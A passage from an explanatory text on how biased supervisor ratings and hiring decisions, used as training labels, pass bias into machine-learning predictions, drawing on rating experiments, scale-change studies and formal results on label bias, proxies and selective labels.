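Other explanations fit the data poorly. Women left the chain less often than men. They took only 0.05 months more leave a year, and managers would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the gap in potential scores. The gap in promotions also persisted among workers over 50, who are less likely to have young children at home. Potential scores explained 77% of the gap in promotions within a state, which were nine-tenths of all promotions. They explained only 12% of the gap in promotions that meant moving to another state, so family commitments may matter more for those.

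In the published version of the study, Benson and colleagues point to stereotyping and strategic retention as explanations for the gender gap in potential scores. In strategic retention, managers give higher scores to people they're afraid of losing. When the chain promoted a colleague over them, men became 32% more likely to leave and women 12% more likely. Managers' estimates of who might quit explained 12–14% of the gap. Strategic retention is the kind of deliberate distortion that Murphy's mediated models describe.

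Still, people with high potential scores got better performance ratings the following year. When the researchers simulated promotions that ignored both potential and gender, the gender gap nearly disappeared, but the people promoted performed worse afterwards. Raising the potential scores of women with top performance ratings closed the gap and improved predicted performance, although managers who knew about such a rule might mark women down in advance.

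The pattern may extend beyond one chain. *Her Opportunities* (Lewis, 2025) summarises work by He, Jachimowicz and Moore, who also found that men were more likely than women to be designated "high potential" and traced part of this difference to how evaluators respond to displays of passion.

### Unequal pay at equal ratings

Pay raises can be biased even among employees with equal ratings, which is a reason not to train on raises instead of ratings. This holds even though raises cost the employer money and so may reflect more careful judgment. *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (Castilla, 2008) found that women and minorities in a large service organisation received less pay than white men with equal performance evaluation scores. Castilla calls this performance-reward bias. Government Executive's *The False Promise of Meritocracy* (2015) quotes the practical result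 that women and minorities needed higher scores to get similar raises.

The organisation Castilla studied first evaluated people and then set their pay. According to a news report quoted by The Society Pages, starting salaries were similar, and Castilla found that the bias arose when a supervisor recommended a raise or the human resources department approved it. Fairer evaluations alone wouldn't have removed this bias. Raises used as labels would contain any bias from the evaluations plus whatever the pay decisions added.

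Equal scores don't prove equal work. The records would look the same if supervisors had inflated the scores of women and minorities and then set raises by their real opinions. But the records do show that some employees got smaller raises for the same score, which is a problem for an organisation that says it pays for performance.

### What the records cannot separate

Suppose women at the customer support firm average 0.3 points below men in their ratings, but both groups resolve the same number of calls per hour. Supervisors may be marking women down. The call system may instead send women the easier calls, so that equal counts hide a difference in skill. Or men may coach new starters more, which supervisors notice. In that case the rating would be fair, and the call count would be deficient because it leaves out coaching.

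Now suppose women also resolve fewer calls. Their lower ratings may be fair, but the firm may instead be sending them the angriest customers. If supervisors see the call counts when they fill in the form, the two measures will agree because the counts influenced the ratings. Comparisons of racial gaps have the same weakness. Similar gaps in ratings and output could mean that supervisors judge fairly, or that unequal assignments affect both measures.

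To account for differences in assignments, analysts usually compare people in the same job, with the same manager or on the same shift. This also hides any discrimination in how the firm made those assignments. At the retail chain, the gap between men's and women's potential scores fell from 0.08 points to 0.06 when Benson and colleagues compared people at the same job level. They left job controls out of their main analysis because women's slower promotion was part of what they wanted to explain.

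The comparison is also uncertain because the chain had next-year ratings only for people who stayed, and its annual staff turnover was about 42%. Low performers were more likely to leave, especially among men, so the men who stayed were a slightly more select group than the women who stayed. This probably made the women's later advantage look smaller than it was. At another employer, departures could distort the comparison in the opposite direction.

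More detailed records would rule out some explanations, but two employees rarely do the same work under the same conditions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving evaluators identical work and changing only the name on it.

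## Experiments in which evaluators judge the same work

In the simplest version of such an experiment, researchers put a man's name on half the copies of an article and a woman's name on the other half, then assign the copies to readers at random. *What's in a Name* (MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt, 2014) cites such experiments from 1968 and 1985, in which students gave higher scores to articles they thought men had written.

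Because both names are on the same work, there is no gap in performance, and any difference in scores beyond chance is the causal effect of the name:

effect of the name = average score under the woman's name − average score under the man's name

Researchers can measure the effect of the name without knowing how good the article is. If it deserves a 3 and readers rate it 4 under one name and 4.5 under the other, the effect is still half a point.

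Each reader normally sees only one version, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. Researchers therefore compare different readers, and random assignment makes the two groups equally strict on average. In small groups, though, a few strict readers can be assigned to the same name by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the average scores of two groups of 20 readers has a standard error of about 0.32 points, so researchers could easily miss a markdown of 0.3 points. They would need about 175 readers per name for an 80% chance of detecting it.

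### Online teachers under two names

A course is harder to keep the same for every evaluator than an article. MacNell and colleagues came close with a five-week online course at a university in North Carolina, where students knew their instructors only through emails and a discussion board. The professor randomly divided 72 students into six groups and assigned four groups to two assistant instructors, a man and a woman. Each assistant taught one group under their own name and one under the other's. Both assistants posted and graded at the same times of day and used the same grading rubrics.

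At the end, 43 students in these four groups rated their instructor from 1 to 5 on a list of qualities. The apparent man got 4.35 for promptness and the apparent woman 3.55, although both had returned work on the same schedule. For fairness, the scores were 4.26 and 3.50. The apparent man scored higher on all twelve questions analysed, but only three of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Three more, and the difference in the overall index, were significant only at the 10% level, which the researchers justified partly by their small sample. A joint test of all twelve questions was significant at the 5% level.

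Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers*, went back to the individual scores. Three students had given their instructor the lowest possible score on all or most questions, and all three were in groups that thought they had a woman. The scores average out as follows, over the same twelve questions:

| Actual instructor | Apparent man | Apparent woman | Apparent woman, without the three lowest raters |
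|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 4.31 | 3.73 | 4.49 |
| Man | 4.18 | 3.69 | 3.91 |

With all students included, instructors scored 0.54 points lower under the woman's name than under the man's. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about zero to 1.1 points. Without the three students, the gap was 0.13 points, and the female instructor scored higher under her own name than under the man's. Uttl and Violo conclude that the gender bias disappears when those students are excluded.

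That goes a little too far. Prejudice may show up as a few students being very harsh towards a woman while most are indifferent to the instructor's gender, and in that case the effect disappears when the harsh students are removed. But three students who would have given anyone terrible scores could also have all landed by chance in the groups that thought they had a woman. The probability of that is about 9%, since those groups held 20 of the 43 students. Two of the three were women, which doesn't settle the question. After Uttl and Violo removed the three, the gap in fairness scores was still half a point, though it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

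The experiment has other weaknesses that more careful statistics can't fix. It involved one man and one woman, who both knew about the study and could have behaved slightly differently under each name. Students in a group shared a discussion board, so one bad exchange could have lowered several ratings at once. MacNell and colleagues wrote that a single case cannot establish a broad pattern, and according to NC State (2014), they considered the study a pilot.

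In a later experiment by Khazan and colleagues, one female teaching assistant helped with two sections of the same online course, presented as a woman in one and as a man in the other. According to Uttl and Violo, in *Gender bias in student evaluation of teaching or mirage?*, the ratings did not differ significantly, although Khazan and colleagues still concluded that students were biased against her. The sample was again small, so the null result is also weak evidence. The two experiments leave the size of any gender effect on teaching ratings very uncertain, and a developer couldn't responsibly use a figure from either to correct such ratings.

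### Ten points or six

Evaluators can also record the same opinion of someone differently because the form is different. Rivera and Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied more than 100,000 student ratings from a North American university that changed its teaching evaluations from a ten-point to a six-point scale. In the most male-dominated fields, women scored lower than men on the ten-point scale, but this gap largely disappeared on the six-point scale.

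The change of scale wasn't randomised, and the teaching could have changed as well. Rivera and Tilcsik therefore gave another set of students the same lecture transcript and randomly varied the instructor's apparent gender and the number of points on the scale. The ten-point scale again produced the larger gender gap. They argue that people associate a perfect 10 with brilliance, and brilliance with men, but don't associate a 6 out of 6 with brilliance in the same way. The scale could therefore change the gender gap in recorded ratings even if students' opinions of the instructors stayed the same.

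Comparing gaps between rating scales takes care, because one point is a larger share of a shorter scale. A gap of 0.3 points covers about 3% of a scale from 1 to 10 but 6% of a scale from 1 to 6. Unless analysts rescale the scores, or compare something like the share of top ratings, a gap can seem smaller on the shorter scale merely because that scale has fewer points.

### Five stars or a thumb

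*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes a home-services platform that, without advance notice, replaced its five-star ratings with the shortest possible scale, a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers had records of 100,759 jobs in the US and Canada and nearly 70,000 customer ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

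Under the five-star system, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. White workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to get five stars. These differences are small, but the platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the change, both groups got the top rating about 95% of the time, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, and the pay gap closed. Rice Business adds that the ratings gap closed for new workers, who had no earlier star ratings.

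Botelho and colleagues suggest that a customer with a mild prejudice can give a non-white worker four stars for excellent work and still feel generous. About 85% of customers gave five stars, so a four was in practice a bad mark. With only a thumbs up or thumbs down to choose from, a satisfied customer could lower the worker's rating only by calling good work bad.

The averages suggest that this is only part of what happened. If every missing five-star rating had become a four, a gap of 4 percentage points would lower the average by 0.04 stars, not 0.07. Unless the researchers adjusted only one of these figures, non-white workers must also have received more ratings of three stars or fewer, which are harder to describe as subtle.

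A more basic problem with the platform records is that customers were rating different jobs. The original gap could partly have reflected real differences in the work or in the customers. A two-point scale would hide small real differences just as it would hide small prejudices, so the disappearance of the gap doesn't by itself prove that it was bias.

Botelho and colleagues' preregistered online experiments deal with this by asking people to rate equivalent work by workers of different races. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Their beliefs had less influence on the thumbs scale. The researchers also told some participants to use the five-star scale but focus on whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with similar beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white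 workers more favourably than those who weren't. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery because the scale itself hadn't changed.

### The form as part of the label

These results mean that bias in training labels depends on the rating scale as well as the raters, so the same customers judging the same work would leave different racial gaps on different scales. Suppose the customer support firm used a ten-point form until 2020 and a five-point form afterwards. Its 5,000 records would then be two sets of labels, possibly with different biases, and rescaling them to a common range wouldn't remove the difference. An analyst who checked only the recent ratings might find no gap between men and women and wrongly assume the older ones had none.

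Recoding old ratings so that four and five stars count as good and anything lower as bad can magnify the effect of prejudice. If supervisors gave some older employees a three for work that deserved a four, recoding would turn a one-point markdown into the difference between good and bad. Recoding would help if the prejudice consisted entirely of giving fours for work that deserved fives. But the experiment with instructions also suggests that people think differently when they expect to make a yes-or-no judgment, and recoding can't change how supervisors thought when they gave the original ratings.

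A shorter scale also records less information. If 95% of the firm's 5,000 employees got a thumbs up, the developers would have only 250 examples of poor performance to learn from, and no way to tell an adequate employee from an outstanding one. Botelho and colleagues think most five-star systems can't make such fine distinctions reliably anyway. Where an employer does need more detail, they suggest several well-defined criteria with a yes-or-no answer for each. That seems to suit supervisors better than a single thumbs up or down, but the dimensions on appraisal forms tend to overlap so heavily that five yes-or-no answers may provide much less information than five independent ones would.

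A short scale does not guarantee fair ratings. At the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, supervisors rated potential from 1 to 3, and women still received lower ratings than men. The wording may matter more there than the number of options, because rating "potential" means guessing about the future, whereas a customer choosing thumbs up or down has just seen the work.

### Which group the bias favours

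These experiments do not show that evaluators always mark women down. The largest body of identity-swap evidence comes from hiring audits, in which researchers send employers made-up applications under men's and women's names and count the favourable replies. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) combines 85 of these audits, covering 361,645 applications between 1976 and 2020. Schaerer and colleagues preregistered the analysis and recruited independent experts to look for faults in it.

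In stereotypically male and gender-balanced jobs, employers' preference for men declined over the period, and from 2009 it had disappeared or even reversed slightly. In stereotypically female jobs, discrimination against men stayed about as strong. Schaerer and colleagues also asked 312 scientists and 499 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups expected the decline but overestimated how much bias against women remained.

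A single average over all jobs would be misleading. If employers favour men by 5 percentage points in half of jobs and women by 5 points in the other half, the average effect is zero, but every applicant still faces discrimination. A firm that filled nursing and engineering posts would need to look at them separately. It would also need to separate decisions from different periods, because an adjustment in women's favour that was right for engineering decisions from 1985 could introduce a new bias if developers applied it to decisions from 2015.

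The audits measure who gets a reply, which is an earlier and cruder judgment than a rating of someone's work. This may explain why women at the retail chain received lower potential scores than men from 2011 to 2015, after the audits had stopped showing a preference for men. An employer can be happy to interview women and still underrate them for promotion. The audits are therefore good evidence about labels such as "invited to interview" but only indirect evidence about supervisors' scores.

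Results for one group also don't transfer to another. The platform study concerned race and covered only male workers, so it doesn't show how customers treat non-white women. Rivera and Tilcsik found their gap in male-dominated fields, and a developer shouldn't assume the same gap in a call centre where most of the staff are women. If raters tend to favour people of their own race, as in the review that the National Research Council quoted, the direction of the bias also depends on who does the rating.

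### From strangers to supervisors

Almost all the raters in these experiments barely knew the person they were rating. An employer reads an application for a minute or so, a customer meets a plumber once, and even MacNell's students had only five weeks of text on a screen. A supervisor has had a year to see how an employee works, and so may rely less on stereotypes about women. But a prejudiced supervisor has also had a year of chances to remember a woman's mistakes and forget a man's. The managers at the retail chain knew the women they were rating, so acquaintance evidently doesn't remove every gap.

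Because identity swaps hold the work fixed, they miss any unfairness in how supervisors assign shifts and training.

Experiments may also understate bias. Botelho and colleagues point out that online participants often guess the purpose of a study about race and adjust their answers. Customers on the platform did not know they were being studied.

Even a perfectly realistic experiment would give only an average bias, which isn't enough to correct individual ratings. Suppose an experiment found that the firm's supervisors mark women down by 0.4 points on average. Every supervisor might take off 0.4 points, or nine in ten might be fair and the tenth might take off four, much like the three students in North Carolina. Adding 0.4 to every woman's stored rating would fix the ratings in the first case. In the second, it would correct the average but leave nine in ten women overrated by 0.4 points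 and the tenth still underrated by 3.6.

The experiment can't directly tell these cases apart, because each evaluator sees the work under only one name. The spread of scores gives a hint. A firm could learn more by giving each of its supervisors many different files with randomly assigned names, then estimating the name's average effect on that supervisor's ratings. Neither method shows what a particular employee's rating would have been under another name. Researchers can get closer to that with a trained model, by entering one person's file under both names and comparing the predictions.

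## How bias in labels reaches predictions

A short derivation shows how large a difference to expect in a two-name test of a model when the ratings behind it are biased. It treats a rating as true performance plus an error:

Y = Y* + B

With enough records and training that minimises squared error, the prediction for a file X is E[Y | X], the average rating of past employees with that file. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

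E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[B | X]

The model outputs the sum of two terms, the average performance of people with this file and the average error in their ratings. The customer support firm wants only the first, but the output doesn't show how much of the total comes from each.

Now assume that B depends only on a person's group. Say the firm's supervisors rate employees under 50 accurately on average and mark older ones down by 0.4 points on average. Let π(X) be the share of people with file X who are under 50. Then

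E[B | X] = −0.4 × (1 − π(X))

The predicted rating falls by the full 0.4 for a file that only older people have, by 0.2 for a file equally common in both groups, and not at all for a file that only younger people have. The reduction is the same for everyone with the same file, so a 35-year-old whose file looks like an older person's also bears part of the penalty.

Averaging this over each group and subtracting gives the gap that the model inherits:

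inherited gap = gap in average B × (average π among younger people − average π among older people)

The bracket is 0 if files give no clue to age and 1 if they reveal it completely.

Isley and colleagues prove the same kind of result for the two-name test in their Proposition 2. They imagine a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application, and define a model's bias as the average difference between its predictions for the two. In their case π is the probability that an application came from a man:

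bias of the model = bias of a model trained on sound labels + gap in average B × average rise in π when the application presents as male

The proposition assumes that the model predicts the label as well as its inputs allow, which in practice takes a lot of records, but it doesn't assume any particular shape for the relationship between files and ratings. For ridge regression, a common linear method, Isley and colleagues show that almost the same equation holds in small samples too. The equation can hold less closely for less linear methods, such as random forests.

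Their other assumption, that the error within a group is unrelated to the rest of the file, is less safe. Supervisors might mark down only older employees who ask for flexible hours, or all the prejudiced supervisors might work at one branch. In either case the model still adds E[B | X] to its predictions, but that term now depends on how well a file predicts a request for flexible hours or the branch, as well as age.

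### A worked example

Suppose equal numbers of younger and older people apply to the firm, both groups would perform equally well, and a model trained on true performance would give them the same average prediction. The files contain clues to age, so π averages 0.8 among the younger applicants and 0.2 among the older ones. The inherited gap is

0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24 points

A gap of 0.24 points between the average predictions for younger and older applicants is small on a five-point scale, but it is larger relative to the spread of predictions, which vary less than ratings do. If predictions within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the gap is 0.8 standard deviations. If the groups are also equal in size, a firm that picks the top 20% of all applicants takes about 30.5% of the younger ones and 9.5% of the older ones.

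The outcome depends heavily on how much the files reveal. With the same markdown and the same spread of predictions:

| Average π, younger / older | Gap in predictions | Younger applicants selected | Older applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.12 | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.24 | 30.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.40 | 35.6% | 4.4% |

The model can select more unequally than the supervisors whose ratings it learned from. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point within each group, the full markdown of 0.4 points is 0.4 standard deviations. Picking the top 20% of employees by their actual ratings would take 25.5% of the younger group and 14.5% of the older. The model passes on only 60% of the markdown, or 0.24 points, but its scores have only 30% of the spread of the ratings. The markdown therefore grows to 0.8 standard deviations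 of the scores. Averaging several supervisors' ratings also made the markdown larger relative to the spread.

### Why deleting the group column changes little

Deleting the applicant's age from the file helps only if it lowers π, the probability that the applicant is younger given the file, for younger applicants and raises it for older ones. Other details may reveal age almost as well. Graduation year is an obvious clue, but several weak clues can also reveal age when combined. If one remaining detail points to the right age group 70% of the time, π averages 0.58 for younger applicants and 0.42 for older ones, and the model inherits 16% of the markdown. With five independent details, each 70% accurate, the averages are about 0.76 and 0.24, and the model inherits about half of the markdown.

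The software can reproduce age bias in the ratings without inferring anyone's age. It gives slightly less credit for an old graduation year or an outdated software certificate because people with those details got lower ratings. Some of these details may also help predict actual performance, so the firm can't simply delete them all.

Redaction can also make the two-name test misleading. If the firm strips every name, pronoun and title before the model reads a file, the male and female versions become the same text, and the test must return zero. Isley and colleagues proved this but also found that models could still predict gender from redacted applications, because men's and women's files differed in subtler ways. A model reading redacted files would pass the test while still scoring the disfavoured group lower.

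A more drastic option is to transform the inputs until they are statistically independent of the group. This makes π the same for everyone and removes the inherited gap. As Isley and colleagues point out, it also forces equal selection rates, so if one group really is better qualified, its members lose the advantage they earned.

Even an input that clearly belongs in the model can pass on bias. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service, which women may be more likely to have done. If readers mark women down, applications that list public service get lower scores than they deserve, and the model gives public service too little weight. This also lowers the predicted scores of men who have done public service.

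### Random error costs precision

Unlike bias, a supervisor's random errors add nothing to E[Y | X] if they average zero for every value of X, so the best predictor of the rating is still the best predictor of performance. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that if the label differs from the truth only by added noise that is independent of the inputs, giving the model more inputs never makes its best predictions of the truth worse.

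*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that a model trained on labels with random noise needs more data to reach the same performance. If all disagreement between two supervisors is treated as random error, a reliability of .60 means the firm needs about two-thirds more records to estimate a group's average as precisely as it could with noise-free ratings.

More records don't reduce label bias. Suppose the firm's 5,000 records are split equally between younger and older employees. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in average ratings would run from about 0.34 to 0.46 points. With 500,000 records, it would run from 0.39 to 0.41. The firm would have a precise estimate of a performance difference that doesn't exist. The inherited gap might grow, because a larger data set lets the software pick up weaker clues to age.

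The distinction between random error and systematic bias is less clear on a real rating form. A supervisor can't give more than 5 out of 5, so errors in rating the very best employees can only lower their scores. If one group has more excellent employees than the other, random errors will lower that group's average rating slightly more. Labels can also be noisier for one group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites chest X-ray data sets in which labels were noisiest for the oldest patients. If that noise averaged zero, it would make predictions for those patients less precise but wouldn't systematically lower them.

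### A gap can appear with sound labels

The first term in Proposition 2, the bias of a model trained on sound labels, need not be zero. Isley and colleagues explain why in Proposition 3, which covers linear models fitted to unlimited data. The model's bias is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's average change when an application switches from female-presenting to male-presenting, multiplied by the weight the model gives that input. So a model is biased in this sense whenever the inputs that change with gender also help, on balance, to predict the label.

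Names can improve predictions if the file leaves out something relevant. Suppose experience on a crisis helpline adds 0.5 points to an employee's performance, half of women and a fifth of men have it, and the firm's files don't record it. Men and women are otherwise alike, and supervisors rate everyone accurately. The best available prediction adds 0.25 points for a woman and 0.10 for a man. Changing the name on a file from a man's to a woman's therefore raises the prediction by 0.15 points, even though the ratings are unbiased.

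The predictions are correct on average for each group, but a man who has worked on a helpline gets only 0.10 points for it, while a woman who hasn't gets 0.25. Recording helpline experience would correct both errors, and the predictions would no longer depend on the person's name.

A two-name test therefore can't prove that labels are biased or that they are sound. A nonzero result may come from missing inputs, which Isley and colleagues suggest could even explain why Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool penalised the word "women's". The result can also be zero when labels are biased. If the firm's supervisors marked women down by 0.15 points, and names revealed gender completely, the markdown would exactly cancel the helpline effect. The firm would discover the markdown only after adding helpline experience to the files.

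Some developers remove any effect of the name by averaging the predictions for both versions of each file. In the example with accurate ratings, everyone would then get 0.175 points for possible helpline experience, which is 0.075 too little for the average woman and 0.075 too much for the average man. Isley and colleagues object more generally that the method removes the difference between the two versions regardless of its cause.

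### More inputs can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model trained on biased labels can fail to ignore useless inputs. Missing inputs are a reason to add more, but developers commonly give a model every input they have because they assume it will ignore any that are useless.

Suppose the firm also uses a model to choose staff for promotion. Ana and Ben work at different branches of equal size. Performance averages 3.5 at both branches and varies equally. Ana's supervisor rates everyone one point too low, while Ben's is accurate on average. Both got a 3 last year.

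Correcting for strictness, Ana's rating was really a 4. With a reliability of .60, the best estimate of someone's performance lies 60% of the way from the average to the corrected rating, which gives 3.8 for Ana and 3.2 for Ben. But next year's rating will come from the same supervisors, so the best forecasts of their ratings are 2.8 for Ana and 3.2 for Ben:

| | Expected performance | Prediction using last rating and branch | Prediction using last rating only |
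|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Including the branch as an input makes the model better at predicting ratings, but it ranks Ben above Ana even though Ana's expected performance is higher. Without the branch, the model predicts the same rating for both, and the average squared difference between its predictions and their expected performance falls from 0.50 to 0.34.

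Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem gives the exact trade-off. Compare a smaller model with a larger one that has extra inputs, and measure both by their mean squared error against Y*:

error of larger model − error of smaller model = gain in predicting the label − 2 × C

C is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and Y* among people with the same values for the smaller model's inputs. It measures whether the extra inputs move predictions in the right direction. With a perfect label, C equals the gain, and the larger model predicts Y* better by that amount. If C is zero or negative, the larger model predicts Y* worse than the smaller one, and the gap grows as it gets better at predicting the label. The theorem assumes that the variables have finite variance and that both models are the best possible predictors of the label from their inputs.

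When a single extra input enters the predictions linearly, modelers should leave it out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the label but not to the truth, or is related to the two in opposite directions.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Two people may have the same arrest record when only one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. Yet that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes the neighbourhood gives them a higher risk score.

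Whether to drop the neighbourhood from the model depends on true reoffending rates, which a developer can't determine from arrest data alone. The researchers took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a US county and simulated true offending under different assumptions. The model without the neighbourhood did better if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the model that included it did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

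Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a better measure of the true outcome in their other case study, which used a synthetic version of hospital data with medical spending as a proxy for medical need. They trained two models to predict future spending, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out past spending and demographics. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every size of care programme they considered, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

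The theorem doesn't identify which inputs to remove, because C depends on Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest getting a better measure for even a small subset of people, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to compare two models. For the firm, that could mean having a few hundred employees handle the same set of test calls and scoring each call without knowing who took it.

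### When bias in hiring reverses

Managers can also be biased in deciding whom to hire, and so who gets a rating at all. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that this bias can have the opposite effect to bias in the ratings, so that the more biased the managers were against a group, the more the model favours it.

Suppose performance is spread evenly from 1 to 5 among both younger and older applicants, whose files are identical except for age. A manager can tell at interview how good each applicant is but doesn't record it. The manager hires younger applicants who are better than a 3 but older ones only if they are better than a 4. Supervisors then rate the recruits accurately. The younger recruits average 4.0 and the older ones 4.5, so a model trained on these ratings scores older applicants half a point higher.

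The result depends on the label and on who is in the training data:

| What the model predicts | Whose records | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | People hired | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Whether the manager hired them | All applicants | 50% | 25% |
| Rating, counting rejected applicants as 0 | All applicants | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A model trained in either of the last two ways inherits the manager's bias, because the hiring decision is now part of the label. Rambachan and Roth prove all three patterns for yes-or-no outcomes.

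The reversal occurs only if labels exist only for the people selected, the manager holds one group to a higher standard but otherwise judges people well, the manager knows something relevant that isn't in the files, and the label itself is unbiased. Rambachan and Roth state the last condition as a limit of their analysis. Random mistakes by the manager don't overturn the result if their distribution meets certain conditions. Removing the group from the inputs makes no difference if the rest of the file reveals it completely, but if the file reveals it only partly, removing it can have an effect in either direction.

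They illustrated the reversal with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. Officers' stated reasons for a stop served as the hidden information, and the researchers deleted some searches to create data sets with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias increased, a model predicting which searches would find contraband put fewer African Americans in the top half for risk, while models predicting the searches themselves put more there. Because the researchers chose the amount of bias, the simulation shows that the mechanism works on realistic data but doesn't show that it affected predictions in New York.

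Supervisors' ratings are rarely unbiased, and an employer that holds older applicants to a higher standard may well underrate the ones it hires. In the example, if supervisors marked the older recruits down by 0.4 points, they would score 4.1, still ahead of the younger ones. If supervisors marked them down by 0.6, they would score 3.9 and fall behind. The same prejudice would then raise the model's predictions for older applicants through stricter hiring and lower them through biased ratings, and the firm couldn't tell from its records which effect was larger.

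Reversal also seems unlikely where managers know little beyond what is in the file. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested whether recruiters used other information at a Fortune 500 company that randomly assigned applications to recruiters, who chose whom to interview without meeting anyone. If recruiters had useful information from outside the file, the strict ones should have chosen better candidates, but their candidates were no more likely to be hired than those of lenient recruiters. A hiring manager who spends an hour with each applicant has far more chance to learn things that are not in the file.

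A reversal that helps a disadvantaged group is still a prediction error. The older applicants in the example average 3, but the model predicts 4.5 for them. It also overrates the younger applicants, though by less.

### The model's choices become the next training data

Once the firm hires by the model's predictions, those predictions determine who gets rated next. If 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people applied, the selection rates from the worked example would produce 305 new ratings of younger employees and 95 of older ones.

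Retraining on these ratings doesn't necessarily make the bias worse. If the firm hires only on the file, and supervisors keep marking older employees down by 0.4 points, people with a given file will get the same average rating as before, so the model will make the same prediction for them. But the firm gets no new ratings for files below the cutoff, so it can discover that the model overrated someone it hired but not that it underrated someone it rejected.

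The bias can grow if the predictions affect later labels or who applies. If supervisors see the predicted scores, the scores can contaminate their ratings, as aptitude scores can, and the next model will learn partly from the last one's output. Some people may also stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a sampling feedback loop, in which selection rates affect who applies in the next round, and one group may eventually disappear from the pool.

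Policing is a more extreme case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a proof by Ensign and colleagues that a predictive policing model can become increasingly biased even if it starts unbiased, because its predictions lead to the arrests it is next trained on. The hiring loop differs because rejecting an applicant produces no record, while sending police to an area produces more records that seem to confirm the prediction.

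One remedy is to select some people in order to learn about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman compared two ways of choosing whom to interview, using 88,666 applications to the company from 2016 to 2019. Both models predicted whether an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed, and the researchers updated them after every 100 applicants. One simply chose the applicants with the best predictions. The other added a bonus for files unlike those already in its training data:

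score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity of the file

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The model with the bonus had a slightly lower hiring rate than the one without it, though both did far better than the recruiters. The bonus covers everything in an applicant's file, including education and work history, so it isn't a racial quota. Li, Raymond and Bergman also found that models with a bonus were better at learning about simulated changes in applicants' quality over time.

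These results come from past records, not a live trial. The researchers could update the models only with people the company had interviewed, and they had to estimate the outcomes for everyone else.

The larger limitation is that the label, being hired, depends on managers' judgments, which Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge may be biased, as performance ratings may be. Exploration addresses a shortage of records but does not correct bias in them. If the customer support firm used an exploration bonus, it would hire more older applicants at first. Their supervisors would mark them down by 0.4 points, and the model would estimate this penalty more precisely. As records of older workers accumulated, the bonus would shrink, and the firm would go back to rejecting older applicants.

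Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that simple methods for keeping decisions fair over time are not guaranteed to do so when labels exist only for people who were accepted. Their method also uses predicted labels for everyone else and accounts for how reliable those predictions are. In partly simulated tests, its results came close to those of a system with access to every true label. But it assumes that accepted people's labels are correct, which is a safer assumption for loan repayments than for supervisors' ratings.

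Nobody knows the label bias, B, in the firm's real records, so nobody can check how much of it reached the predictions. Researchers can check this if they add a known bias to the labels.

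## Experiments that plant a known bias in the labels

Researchers can plant a bias by taking a set of records, treating the existing labels as correct, and changing some of them by a rule they choose. They then train a model on the changed labels and compare its predictions with the original labels. Since they know the bias they added, they can measure how much of it reached the predictions and how much worse the resulting decisions were.

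### A planted advantage for men

Isley and colleagues did this with 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each contained a resume, transcripts, letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most getting between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and made a biased copy:

biased score = original score + Z for men, original score − Z for women

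Z is a random number with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers varied b from 0 to 2.5. Men gain b on average and women lose b, so the planted gap is 2b, or at most five points.

The researchers turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. They added some structured data, but not gender, to represent each applicant as a list of about 1,000 numbers. They then trained ridge regression models to predict the biased scores from these lists, and always tested the models on applications left out of training.

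Even with gender left out, another set of models predicted it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given one man's and one woman's application, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

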